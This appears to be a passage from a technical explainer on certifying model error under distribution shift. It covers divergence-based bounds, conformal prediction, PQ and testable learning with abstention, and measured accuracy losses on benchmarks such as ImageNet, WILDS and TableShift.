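For error rates, the bound has a short geometric proof. Take the square roots of all the p(z) as the coordinates of an arrow. Its length is 1, because probabilities add up to 1. Draw a second arrow for q. The angle θ between the two arrows satisfies cos θ = 1 − H². Let φ be the angle between the first arrow and the subspace of cases that the model gets right. The training risk is then sin²φ. Turning from the first arrow to the second can increase this angle by at most θ, so

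R_Q(f) ≤ sin²(φ + θ)

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees. A risk of 2% corresponds to φ = 8.13° and a radius of 0.1 to θ = 8.11°, so the certified risk is sin²(16.24°), or 7.8%. Larger radii quickly become expensive:

| Radius | Share of entirely new cases it allows | Certified risk for a model with 2% training risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 7.8% |
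| 0.2 | 8% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 58% |

Weber and colleagues prove a more general formula for any bounded loss, which uses only the loss's average and variance. To apply it, the certifier runs the model on a held-out sample from P, computes upper limits for both quantities, and puts them into the formula with the radius, without needing to look inside the model. At 99% confidence, the method gave informative certificates for networks that classify photographs, reviews and pairs of sentences, including one for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object.

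Weber and colleagues then generated 100,000 random changes in the class proportions of two datasets. The bounds held, but the certified error was clearly higher than the actual error. One reason is that the ball also contains much worse shifts than a change in proportions. For example, if the share of patients with sepsis rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes, the Hellinger distance is 0.18, and a model with 2% training risk is certified to have a risk of at most 15%. But this shift can at most triple the risk, to 6%.

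The worst case does sometimes occur. In another test, Weber and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the digits 0–4, all colored green, from the digits 5–9, all colored red. The classifier learned to use the color, so it was perfect on digits colored this way and failed when the colors were swapped. If a tenth of the deployment digits have swapped colors, the distance is 0.23, and the certified upper bound on the error rate is 10% for a model with no training errors. A classifier that gets every swapped digit wrong, and no others, has exactly that error rate.

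### Certificates based on how far inputs move

Hellinger distance does not depend on how similar two inputs are. If a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter than any training image, the distributions no longer overlap and the Hellinger distance is 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it would be small in this case.

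Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, combine a limit ρ on this distance with a limit L on how fast the model's loss can change as the input moves:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ρL

If the scanner moves images by an average of 0.01 and the loss changes by at most L = 3 per unit of movement, the risk rises by at most 3 percentage points. The certifier can compute L from the network's weights.

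Gokavarapu and colleagues also describe where certification fails. If the correct answers can change, risk can rise from 0 to 100% even when the inputs move arbitrarily little. Without a known finite limit on L, the bound guarantees nothing. Exact verification can take too much computing time, because a network with s switching units can have 2^s pieces that behave differently, and an exact method may have to check at least half of them. Faster methods compute looser limits, so they can fail to certify a safe model. Searching for failures doesn't solve this, because the search can miss rare ones.

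The theorem also needs a condition that Gokavarapu and colleagues leave out. Their proof compares the loss at two inputs as if both had the same distribution of correct answers. For example, a model that always answers "no sepsis" has an L of 0 because its output never changes, so the bound implies that its risk can't rise. But if sicker patients raise the share with sepsis from 10% to 30%, its risk also rises from 10% to 30%, even under covariate shift. The bound can be repaired by assuming that the chance that each answer is correct changes slowly from one input to the next, and adding a term for that rate of change. This is the smoothness assumption again, which unlabeled inputs can't confirm.

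### Prediction sets under covariate shift

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each case and guarantees a minimum rate at which the set contains the correct one. Suppose a fixed model predicts a number, and a certifier measures the size of its error on n held-out cases. If the next case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors. The certifier can therefore take roughly the 90th percentile of the held-out errors and extend an interval that far on either side of the prediction. For any model and any distribution, this interval contains the true answer at least 90% of the time.

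Tibshirani and colleagues extend the method to covariate shift by weighting each held-out error by the density ratio at its input. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, each with five features. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true answer 90.2% of the time without shift, but only 82.2% when the test cases were resampled to simulate a shift. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under shift to 90.8%, and weighting by an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%. This was a favorable test, because there were few features and one of the two methods for estimating the ratio had exactly the right mathematical form.

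The guarantee assumes that the answers stay the same, that every deployment input can occur in training, and that the certifier knows the ratio. Even then, an input that is much more common in deployment than in training can get an infinitely wide interval. With 1,000 held-out cases of average weight 1, this happens to the 90% interval for any new input with a weight above 111. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that the standard version requires a deployment distribution that doesn't depend on the training data. A model that influences which cases it sees next can violate this requirement, but researchers have extended the method to some kinds of this feedback.

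*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) guarantees coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution, without requiring a known density ratio. It does this by using a higher percentile of the held-out errors. If the average squared density ratio could be as high as 1.1, a 90% guarantee requires about the 96th percentile, and if it could be 2, about the 99th.

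### Who sets the limit

All of these certificates take W, the ratio or the radius as given. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls the radius a "tunable parameter". *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift* (Tanaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which selects small training sets meant to withstand a shift, assumes in a footnote that the weights of the training cases lie within a distance of 1 from equal weights. For 10,000 cases, that allows every weight to change by 1%, or a single weight to double. With the same radius around 10,000 test cases, a measured error rate of 2% could rise by at most 0.14 percentage points.

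Unlabeled deployment inputs are more useful for showing that a shift exceeds an assumed limit than for showing that it stays within one. Suppose some kind of input makes up 1% of deployment and never appears among 10,000 training inputs. Its training frequency is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence, so W is at least 33. The data provide no upper limit on W, because the training frequency could be zero. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from samples remains largely an open problem. Unlabeled inputs also don't show whether the labels have changed. For the hospital whose new definition of sepsis reversed 10% of the labels, the distance is 0 between the inputs but 0.32 between the cases, which include the labels.

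Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of radius a longstanding problem and propose estimating it from variation within the current data. They search the held-out cases for regions where the prediction sets do worst, and choose a radius large enough to restore coverage there. They reason that future data may well differ from today's average as much as parts of today's data do. They describe the method as well motivated but heuristic. It suits changes in the proportions of familiar kinds of patients, but not the appearance of a new disease.

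Past shifts are better evidence if there are enough of them. If the next shift is a random draw from the same source as k earlier ones, the chance that it is larger than all of them is at most 1/(k + 1). Supporting a radius with 95% confidence therefore takes 19 past shifts, and 99% confidence takes 99. A certifier who has labels from those shifts doesn't need a radius, because the same argument applies directly to the model's performance. The Epic Sepsis Model had independent tests at 11 outside sites, so a twelfth site drawn at random in the same way would have at most a one-in-twelve chance of a worse result than all 11.

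The weak point is the assumption of a random draw. Hospitals that publish evaluations are not a random sample of hospitals, and year-to-year comparisons of records from before 2020 would not have included a shift like the arrival of COVID-19. Anyone who relies on past shifts is claiming that they are representative of future ones, usually on the basis of a very small sample.

A developer can avoid forecasting the shift by treating the limit as a specification, like the weight limit on a bridge. The certified maximum error rate then holds only while the shift stays within the limit, and someone has to check after release that it does.

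## Testing for shift and refusing to answer

After release, a certifier can at least examine the inputs that arrive, even if nobody has labeled them. The impossibility theorems apply to learners that must answer every input. A learner that may refuse can meet a weaker guarantee, that it will either answer well or not answer, however far the inputs have shifted. Researchers have studied two forms of refusal. In PQ learning, the learner refuses individual inputs, while in testable learning with distribution shift, it accepts or rejects the whole deployment sample.

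### Refusing single inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, named after the two distributions P and Q. The learner receives labeled training cases and unlabeled deployment inputs. It returns a model and a rule for which inputs to refuse. One rule from a known class must give the correct answers in both training and deployment, but P and Q can be anything. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then achieves

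(share of training inputs refused) + (share of deployment inputs answered wrongly) ≤ ε

Refusals are counted on training inputs because no learner can guarantee few refusals in deployment. If every deployment input is of a new kind, refusing all of them may be the only safe choice. Counting refusals on training inputs still rules out a learner that refuses everything. If the shift also satisfies a density ratio cap W, the refusal and error rates in deployment are each at most W times their rates in training.

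Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a model h that makes no errors on the training cases.
2. Search the class for a second model that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many deployment inputs as possible, ignoring those already refused.
3. If the two models disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

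The proof uses the fact that the true rule is always a candidate in step 2, because it belongs to the class and agrees with h on every training input. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, the search would have found that much disagreement and continued. Each round refuses more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Since the algorithm never refuses an input from its training sample, it will refuse few new inputs from P if the sample was large enough.

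Rosenfeld and Garg find their critic by much the same search. They had to assume that the true rule disagrees with the model no more than the critic does, but here this follows from assuming that the true rule is in the class.

A simple case shows why the learner needs to see deployment inputs. Suppose that inputs lie on a line, the correct answer is "yes" only inside one unknown interval, and every training answer is "no". The interval could lie in any gap between neighboring training inputs. One deployment input in a gap is not concerning, but if 500 out of 10,000 fall in the same gap, the model could be wrong on all 500. A learner that refuses to answer in every gap with more than 100 deployment inputs, and answers "no" elsewhere, makes at most 100 errors. Goldwasser and colleagues compare such a cluster to lung scans from the first COVID-19 patients, which might have looked normal individually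 but suspicious as a group.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. With a million training cases, a million deployment inputs and a class of VC dimension 10, Rejectron refuses at most 3.4% of training inputs and errs on at most 6.8% of deployment inputs, with 95% confidence. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the limits are 34% and 68%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no learner can do much better in general. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, versus about twice as much without shift. The best possible guarantee is weaker when no model in the class is perfect. If the best model errs on 2% of cases in both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its training refusals and deployment errors are both below 5%.

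Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method, which the theorem does not cover, on handwritten letters. The training data contained eight lowercase letters. One deployment sample was half capitals, and another was half near-copies of a few images that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, an existing method that sets its refusal rule without using deployment inputs, had an error rate of only 0.8% on the sample with capitals but misread the near-copies. The simplified method, which compares training and deployment inputs, kept both errors and refusals low on both samples when its threshold was well chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against refusing inputs instead of collecting better data, because the refusals may fall mostly on groups that the training data neglected.

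### Rejecting the whole sample

Rejectron's search requires finding the best-fitting model in a class, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by letting the learner reject the deployment sample as a whole. Their learner makes two promises, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

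- If it accepts, its model errs on at most a share ε of deployment inputs.
- If the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The second promise rules out a learner that always rejects. It doesn't prevent the learner from rejecting after a harmless shift.

Testing directly whether two distributions are equal can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each input. Klivans and colleagues instead compare only certain averages, called moments. Their most general algorithm assumes that the certifier knows the distribution of training inputs, for example that the measurements are independent and follow standard bell curves. It has three steps:

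1. Take every product of up to 2k measurements, such as temperature squared or temperature times heart rate, and average it over the deployment inputs.
2. Compare each average with its value under the known training distribution. Reject the sample if any of them differs by more than a small tolerance.
3. Otherwise, code the training answers as +1 and −1 and fit a polynomial p of degree at most k to them by least squares. Answer "yes" wherever p is positive.

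The method works for classes in which every model f can be sandwiched between two polynomials of degree at most k. The lower polynomial l is never above f, the upper polynomial u is never below it, and the average of (u − l)² over the training inputs is small. Suppose that f is the true rule. Then at every input

(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − l)² + 2(u − l)²

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of the moments that the algorithm compared. If the sample passed, this average is nearly the same in deployment as in training. It is small in training because u and l are close together there and p fits the answers at least about as well as l does. So the average of (p − f)² is also small in deployment. Wherever the model gives the wrong answer, p and f differ by at least 1, so the error rate can't exceed that average.

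Every model in the class has its own sandwiching polynomials, so matching the moments transfers the bound for all of them at once, whichever one is the true rule. The certifier therefore doesn't need to know f, l or u.

The number of moments grows quickly, from about 10,600 with 20 measurements and products of up to four to 47 trillion with 100 measurements and products of up to ten. Smaller values of ε require longer products. For linear classifiers, Klivans and colleagues reduced the computation by using the training data to locate the boundary between "yes" and "no" very precisely. The learner then only has to count the deployment inputs that lie too close to the boundary to classify with certainty, and reject if there are too many. If nearly all the training answers are the same, the boundary is too far from the data to locate, so the learner instead uses a modest number of moments to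 check that few deployment inputs could lie beyond it.

Some classes have no efficient learner of this kind, even when the training inputs follow bell curves. One example is the class of rules that answer "yes" inside a convex region (one without dents or holes). When the number of measurements, d, is large, a learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training cases or deployment inputs to guarantee an error rate of 10%. For 1,000 measurements, that is about a trillion.

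### Networks with one hidden layer

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended testable learning to neural networks that predict numbers. A network with one hidden layer computes several weighted sums of its inputs, passes each through a fixed curve, and adds up the results with further weights. If the curve is a sigmoid, which is S-shaped, their learner runs in time polynomial in the number of measurements, the size of the answers and 1/ε. When it accepts, the typical (root-mean-square) error in deployment is at most

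opt + λ + ε

where opt is the lowest training error of any network in the class, and λ is the joint error, here measured in the same units.

The learner needs no assumptions about the deployment inputs. The training inputs must be bounded and hypercontractive, which roughly means that polynomials of the inputs rarely take values far above their typical size. The network's weights and the answers in both training and deployment must also be bounded. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit on the deployment answers is necessary. Without one, a single enormous answer on a rare input could make the average squared error arbitrarily large.

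This guarantee covers only the model that the learner fits by a form of polynomial regression, not a network that a developer has trained in the usual way. The learner's model is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best small network. The running time also rises steeply for other networks. For a single ReLU unit, which outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, the time grows exponentially with 1/ε. For deeper networks with general curves, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of units in the first layer, which is in the thousands for modern networks.

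### Why the two kinds of refusal are equivalent

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (May 2026) proved that identifying the inputs that caused the trouble takes at most a polynomial factor more computing time than rejecting the whole sample, although it seems much harder. The result assumes nothing about the training distribution.

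Researchers already knew how to turn a PQ learner into a testable learner. The testable learner runs the PQ learner on the deployment sample and rejects the sample if the PQ learner refuses more than a 2ε fraction of the inputs. Otherwise, it answers the refused inputs too, which adds at most 2ε to the error rate.

The new proof works in the opposite direction, starting from a testable learner. If the learner accepts, its model can answer every input. If it often rejects, it must be able to distinguish samples of deployment inputs from samples of training inputs. The proof takes a sample of m training inputs and replaces them with deployment inputs one at a time. The chance of acceptance falls by a noticeable amount in total, so at least one replacement must cause at least 1/m of the fall. Comparing the learner's decisions at that step gives a test that distinguishes a single training input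 from a single deployment input slightly better than chance.

Klivans and colleagues combine many of these weak tests to sort inputs into regions. In some regions the testable learner accepts, so its model for that region can answer. Other regions contain almost only deployment inputs, and the combined learner refuses to answer there. The remaining regions contain almost only training inputs, so any answer will do because few deployment inputs fall there. The combined learner is a PQ learner whose refusal and error rates are at most a constant multiple of ε.

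Known obstacles to PQ learning therefore apply to testable learning too. Without assumptions about the training distribution, testable learning of linear classifiers to an error of ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of a rule that outputs "yes" only when about 1/ε linear classifiers all do. In May 2026, it was still an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm could learn such a rule for even two linear classifiers, although a single one is easy to learn without shift. The obstacle is computing time rather than data, because Rejectron needs only a moderate number of cases if its search can run for as long as necessary.

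Efficient learners therefore have to assume something about the training distribution. A certifier can test such an assumption on the training data, but real records are unlikely to follow independent bell curves.

### Asking for labels

The obstacle disappears if the learner can query the correct answers for inputs it chooses. Klivans and colleagues gave a polynomial-time PQ learner for linear classifiers that makes no assumption about either distribution. It makes all its queries before it receives any deployment inputs.

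For a boundary through the origin, the learner draws random inputs in all directions, asks for the answer to each, reverses the sign of those with the answer "no", and averages them all. The average points almost exactly at right angles to the boundary. The learner then answers only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that the small remaining error in its direction can't change the answer. If too many training inputs lie close to the boundary, the learner stretches and rotates the space to move some of them away from it, then repeats the procedure on the inputs it has not yet answered. It stops when it refuses only a small share of the training inputs.

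With high probability, every answer this learner gives is correct, whatever the deployment distribution, so it doesn't need any deployment inputs. This guarantee has two demanding requirements, that the true rule is exactly linear and that somebody can answer questions about invented inputs. A clinician given a chart with a random combination of temperature, heart rate and blood pressure may be unable to say whether that patient would have developed sepsis. The learner may also refuse most deployment inputs if they differ enough from the training inputs.

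### What passing a test leaves unknown

All of these guarantees assume that one rule gives the correct answers in both distributions, or that λ is small. Unlabeled inputs can't reveal a failure of this assumption. When the hospital redefined sepsis, for example, the charts stayed the same. A testable learner's second promise therefore requires it to accept with high probability, even though a previously perfect model is now wrong on 10% of the charts.

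The general version of the moment-matching guarantee allows for imperfect models and bounds the error by 32λ + ε. In the hospital, λ is at least 10%, so the bound is above 300%. Even a λ of 2% gives a bound of 64%. Klivans and colleagues used a version of the two-worlds argument in 2023 to prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. The sharper guarantee that Stavropoulos derived from shift multiaccuracy also depends on λ.

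In the example of alternating points on a line, the test can pass even though the model is wrong on every deployment input. Each moment of the deployment inputs is within 0.01 of the corresponding training moment, so a test with a slightly larger tolerance accepts them. This is consistent with the theorem because λ is large in that example, at 0.98.

Apart from the learner that asks for labels, these methods also need a sample of deployment inputs, so a developer can't issue the certificate from training data alone. The certificate covers only the distribution that produced the sample and lapses when the inputs change again. A hospital could test every week, but at 95% confidence, up to 5% of the tests, or two to three a year, could give a false certificate. To keep the chance of any false certificate in a year below 5%, each weekly test needs a confidence level of about 99.9%. If the inputs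 change mid-week, the sample will mix old and new cases.

### Alarms and estimates in practice

Companies that monitor deployed models mostly use shift detectors, which compare recent inputs with earlier ones, often one feature at a time, and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that these measures correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. Losing a whole group of features may hardly affect a model's performance, while a short delay in updating another feature may seriously reduce it. An alarm can therefore be a useful reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm puts no bound on the error rate.

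Leest and colleagues' own method, published in October 2026, estimates a model's current performance before the correct answers arrive. Their main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them are likely to leave. It may also fall because the software failed to match users to their listening records and filled in zeros, even though their behavior hasn't changed. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases.

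Existing estimators assume one cause or the other. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport, as used here, treats it as a change in how the same users' features were recorded. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate was from the true F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of departures caught with the share of predicted departures that were right:

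| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well only for the cause it assumed. When both causes were present, assuming no change worked better than using either estimator. The matching failure violates the covariate shift assumption, because a recorded zero no longer implies the same chance of leaving.

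Leest and colleagues instead use logs from the data pipeline to find out which records failed. They then reproduce both the failures and the population change on older, labeled data, and measure the model's performance there. Separating these two causes generally improved the estimates in their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults. The method gives an estimate, not an upper bound on error, and it depends on the logs recording the fault. Engineers can also use it to find which repair would help most, which they can't do with a detector or a certificate.

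Domain certification for language models does give a guarantee, but about a different kind of failure. It limits the probability that a model produces a given off-topic text, whatever the prompt. For example, a bank might train a small reference model only on banking conversations. The reference model assigns each text y a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt. When the large model proposes y in reply to a prompt x, with probability L(y | x), the system releases the text only if

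L(y | x) ≤ c × G(y)

for a fixed number c. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then refuses. In each attempt, the probability of releasing y is at most c × G(y), so the overall probability is at most T × c × G(y) for every possible prompt.

The number c must be very large, because the reference model can't use the prompt to predict a good reply. If c is 10^40, T is 3 and the reference model gives a particular cake recipe a probability of 10^−60, the chatbot will produce that recipe with a probability of at most 3 × 10^−20. Like the cap on the dosing program, this bound requires no assumption about who uses the system. But it applies to each text separately, and there are so many possible off-topic texts that their combined probability could be substantial. It also doesn't limit errors within the domain, so the chatbot may still quote the wrong interest rate.

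## What measured shifts show about real models

Researchers have measured how much accuracy models usually lose under real shifts, which these proofs can't establish. Their benchmarks have correct answers for both the original and the shifted data. Real models rarely fail as badly as the impossibility theorems allow, but they often lose ten or twenty points of accuracy, and the size of the loss is hard to predict.

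### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to collect a new test set from the same distribution as ImageNet's. They took photographs from a similar upload period on Flickr, the original source, and hired crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was typically 11 to 14 points lower, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. Sampling error could explain about one point of the drop. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten categories, and models lost 3 to 15 points on it.

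Developers had tuned their models on the old test sets for years, which could have inflated the old scores. But later models, which could have benefited most from this tuning, lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new images were slightly harder, although they can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, the new images were not noticeably harder for people.

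The difficulty depended on a detail of the procedure. At least ten workers looked at each candidate photograph and selected it if it showed the named object. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using different rules for how many workers had to select an image:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
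|---|---|---|
| Match the selection rates of the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Require a rate of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest rates | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labeled Flickr photographs, and a developer could defend any of them as representative. But the choice of rule changed the average accuracy by 14 points.

The rule that matched the old selection rates (71% on average) should have reproduced the old difficulty, but it didn't. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains part of the failure. A rate based on ten workers is noisy, and the Flickr pool contained many more doubtful images than the old test set, which its creators had already filtered. Suppose workers select clear images 90% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time. An image that eight of ten workers selected has an 82%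 chance of being clear if the two kinds are equally common, but only a 52% chance if doubtful images are four times as common. Matching the measured rates therefore let in images whose true rates were lower.

A certifier who assumed that the new images came from the old distribution would have allowed only for the small sampling error expected with 10,000 cases, and would have been wrong by about ten points. This was a favorable case, since the researchers had the original instructions and were trying to reproduce the distribution.

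### Losses across hospitals, cameras and regions

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained standard models on each and compared their scores with and without the shift. Seven of the results were:

| Task | What changes | Measure | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumors in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
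| Identify animals in automatic photographs | Camera | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Year | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Find wheat heads in photographs of fields | Location | Accuracy, averaged over locations | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Detect toxic comments | From the average to the worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
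| Predict star ratings from reviews | From the average to the worst-served tenth of reviewers | Accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Complete computer code | Code repository | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

A low score in a new place doesn't prove that the shift caused it, because the task may be harder there. The wheat models, for example, were trained mostly on European fields and tested on North American ones, and wheat heads are harder to detect where wheat grows densely. Where Koh and colleagues had enough data, they therefore trained a second model whose training data also included labeled cases from the new places, and tested both models there. The wheat and satellite comparisons in the table use this method, so the task's difficulty can't explain those gaps.

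The same check ruled out another suspected shift. Koh and colleagues examined records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models that predicted whether the person had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations. But training only on those groups or locations did not help, and the groups with the worst results made up over 90% of the data. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records for these groups were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

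Shifts can also combine. In the satellite data, accuracy differed little between regions until the test images came from later years.

These figures overstate how much a typical shift lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops. They left out object recognition for self-driving cars across locations, Amazon reviews across product categories and over time, and Yelp reviews across users and over time, because those shifts caused no large drop. Some real shifts are therefore nearly harmless, but we can't estimate what share from a benchmark that excludes them.

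### Training methods meant to resist shift

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all training cases. Many researchers have proposed methods meant to resist shift better, usually by looking for patterns that hold in several domains at once, such as several hospitals. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets. They trained on all but one domain of each dataset and tested on the one left out, such as cartoons. They trained 45,900 networks to give every method the same conditions and the same amount of tuning.

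When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains and the best special method averaged 67.2%. They also tried two other ways of choosing the settings, and no special method beat ordinary training by more than a point under any of the three. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) applies the same kind of controlled comparison to models that combine several types of input. It attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

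Koh and colleagues got similar results on WILDS with three alternatives to ordinary training. On the tumor slides, all three did worse than ordinary training, but scores varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance. The exception was toxic comments, where a method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%. The shift there was a change in the proportions of known groups, which were available to the method during training. The improved accuracy was still 22 points below the 92% average under ordinary training.

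A few newer methods do better on narrower problems. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods on spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but have no lasting connection with the answer. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the background usually matches the kind of bird in training but may not in testing. Most existing methods helped little, and some did worse than ordinary training. The paper's own method, which also uses a few unlabeled deployment inputs, improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, but by only 6.6% on digits with misleading colors.

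Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each method assumes a different regularity across domains, that the developer can't test the assumption, and that "only time can tell" whether the choice was good. The same applies to ordinary training, which assumes that nothing changes.

### Tables of records

Hospitals, banks and public agencies keep most of their data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each measurement. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks using such tables. With a standard method based on decision trees, accuracy fell by between 1.3 points, when predicting incomes in a new region, and 34.5 points, when predicting students' answers at new schools. It fell by 6.1 points when predicting sepsis in patients with a different length of stay. Like Koh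 and colleagues, Gardner and colleagues included only tasks where standard methods showed a loss.

No method consistently beat the tree-based ones or eliminated the losses. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the performance gap between familiar and shifted data, but mainly by doing worse on the familiar data. Reporting only the gap would make such a model look safer without benefiting its users. Two years later, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, still described tree-based methods as the state of the art for tabular data, in both robustness and accuracy.

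Accuracy fell more where the proportion of "yes" answers had changed more, with a correlation of 0.71. A change in that proportion can lower accuracy by itself. For example, a model that is right on 90% of "no" cases and 60% of "yes" cases has an accuracy of 87% when a tenth of the answers are "yes" and 81% when three-tenths are. Across all tasks and methods, the change in the proportion of "yes" answers and the accuracy on familiar data together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. But a developer can't use this relationship to predict accuracy before release, because calculating the change requires labels from deployment.

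A change in the proportion of answers can come from covariate shift, such as sicker patients, or from concept shift, such as a wider definition of sepsis. Gardner and colleagues measured each kind of shift separately and found no clear relation between either one and the losses. An exploratory analysis gave them some reason to think that covariate shift explained most of the remaining losses.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They tested 86,000 combinations of models and settings on five tabular datasets and found that concept shift was the most common kind of shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives a plausible reason. People label a photograph of a dog the same way wherever it was taken, so shifts in image data mostly affect the inputs. A table leaves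 out much of what determines the answer, so the same input can have different correct answers in different places. For example, two workers with the same age, schooling and occupation can earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ, and the table may have no column that records the local economy.

The two studies used different datasets and measures, so neither refutes the other. If Liu and colleagues' finding holds for tabular data in general, checking unlabeled deployment inputs will miss much of the problem in hospitals and banks, because those inputs can't reveal concept shift. Robust training methods don't solve this problem either. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023), a revision of their paper last updated in August 2025, reports that these methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the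 set of distributions the robust methods guarded against or the radius of that set.

### Accuracy on the line

Although the size of a loss is hard to foresee, it is often remarkably regular across models. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a model's new accuracy was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The formula is accurate for the stronger models but less so for weak ones. For a model that fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, it gives 18.8%. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data and fitted a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy (R²) for a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 98.4% for the satellite images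 in WILDS. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of familiar training data moved it along the line but not off it.

On the ImageNet line, training and deployment accuracy differ by more than ten points, yet one closely predicts the other. The classical error bounds don't predict this relationship. They limit how far the two accuracies can differ, so they can make deployment accuracy predictable only by forcing it to be close to training accuracy.

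Recht and colleagues show with a simple model how a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty t, every classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy on that set is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

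Applying the inverse of Φ, known as the probit transformation, leaves a straight-line function of s. This is true for every test set, so the transformed accuracies on any two test sets also lie on a line. On this scale, the line for ImageNet fitted models with old accuracies from 21% to 83%. (Miller and colleagues used the same scale, because it made their lines straighter.)

As a rough check, suppose that the new ImageNet images differ from the old ones only in average difficulty. If we estimate that difference from the best model, which fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, we would expect AlexNet, a 2012 network that scored 56.5% on the old images, to score 42% on the new ones. It scored 44%.

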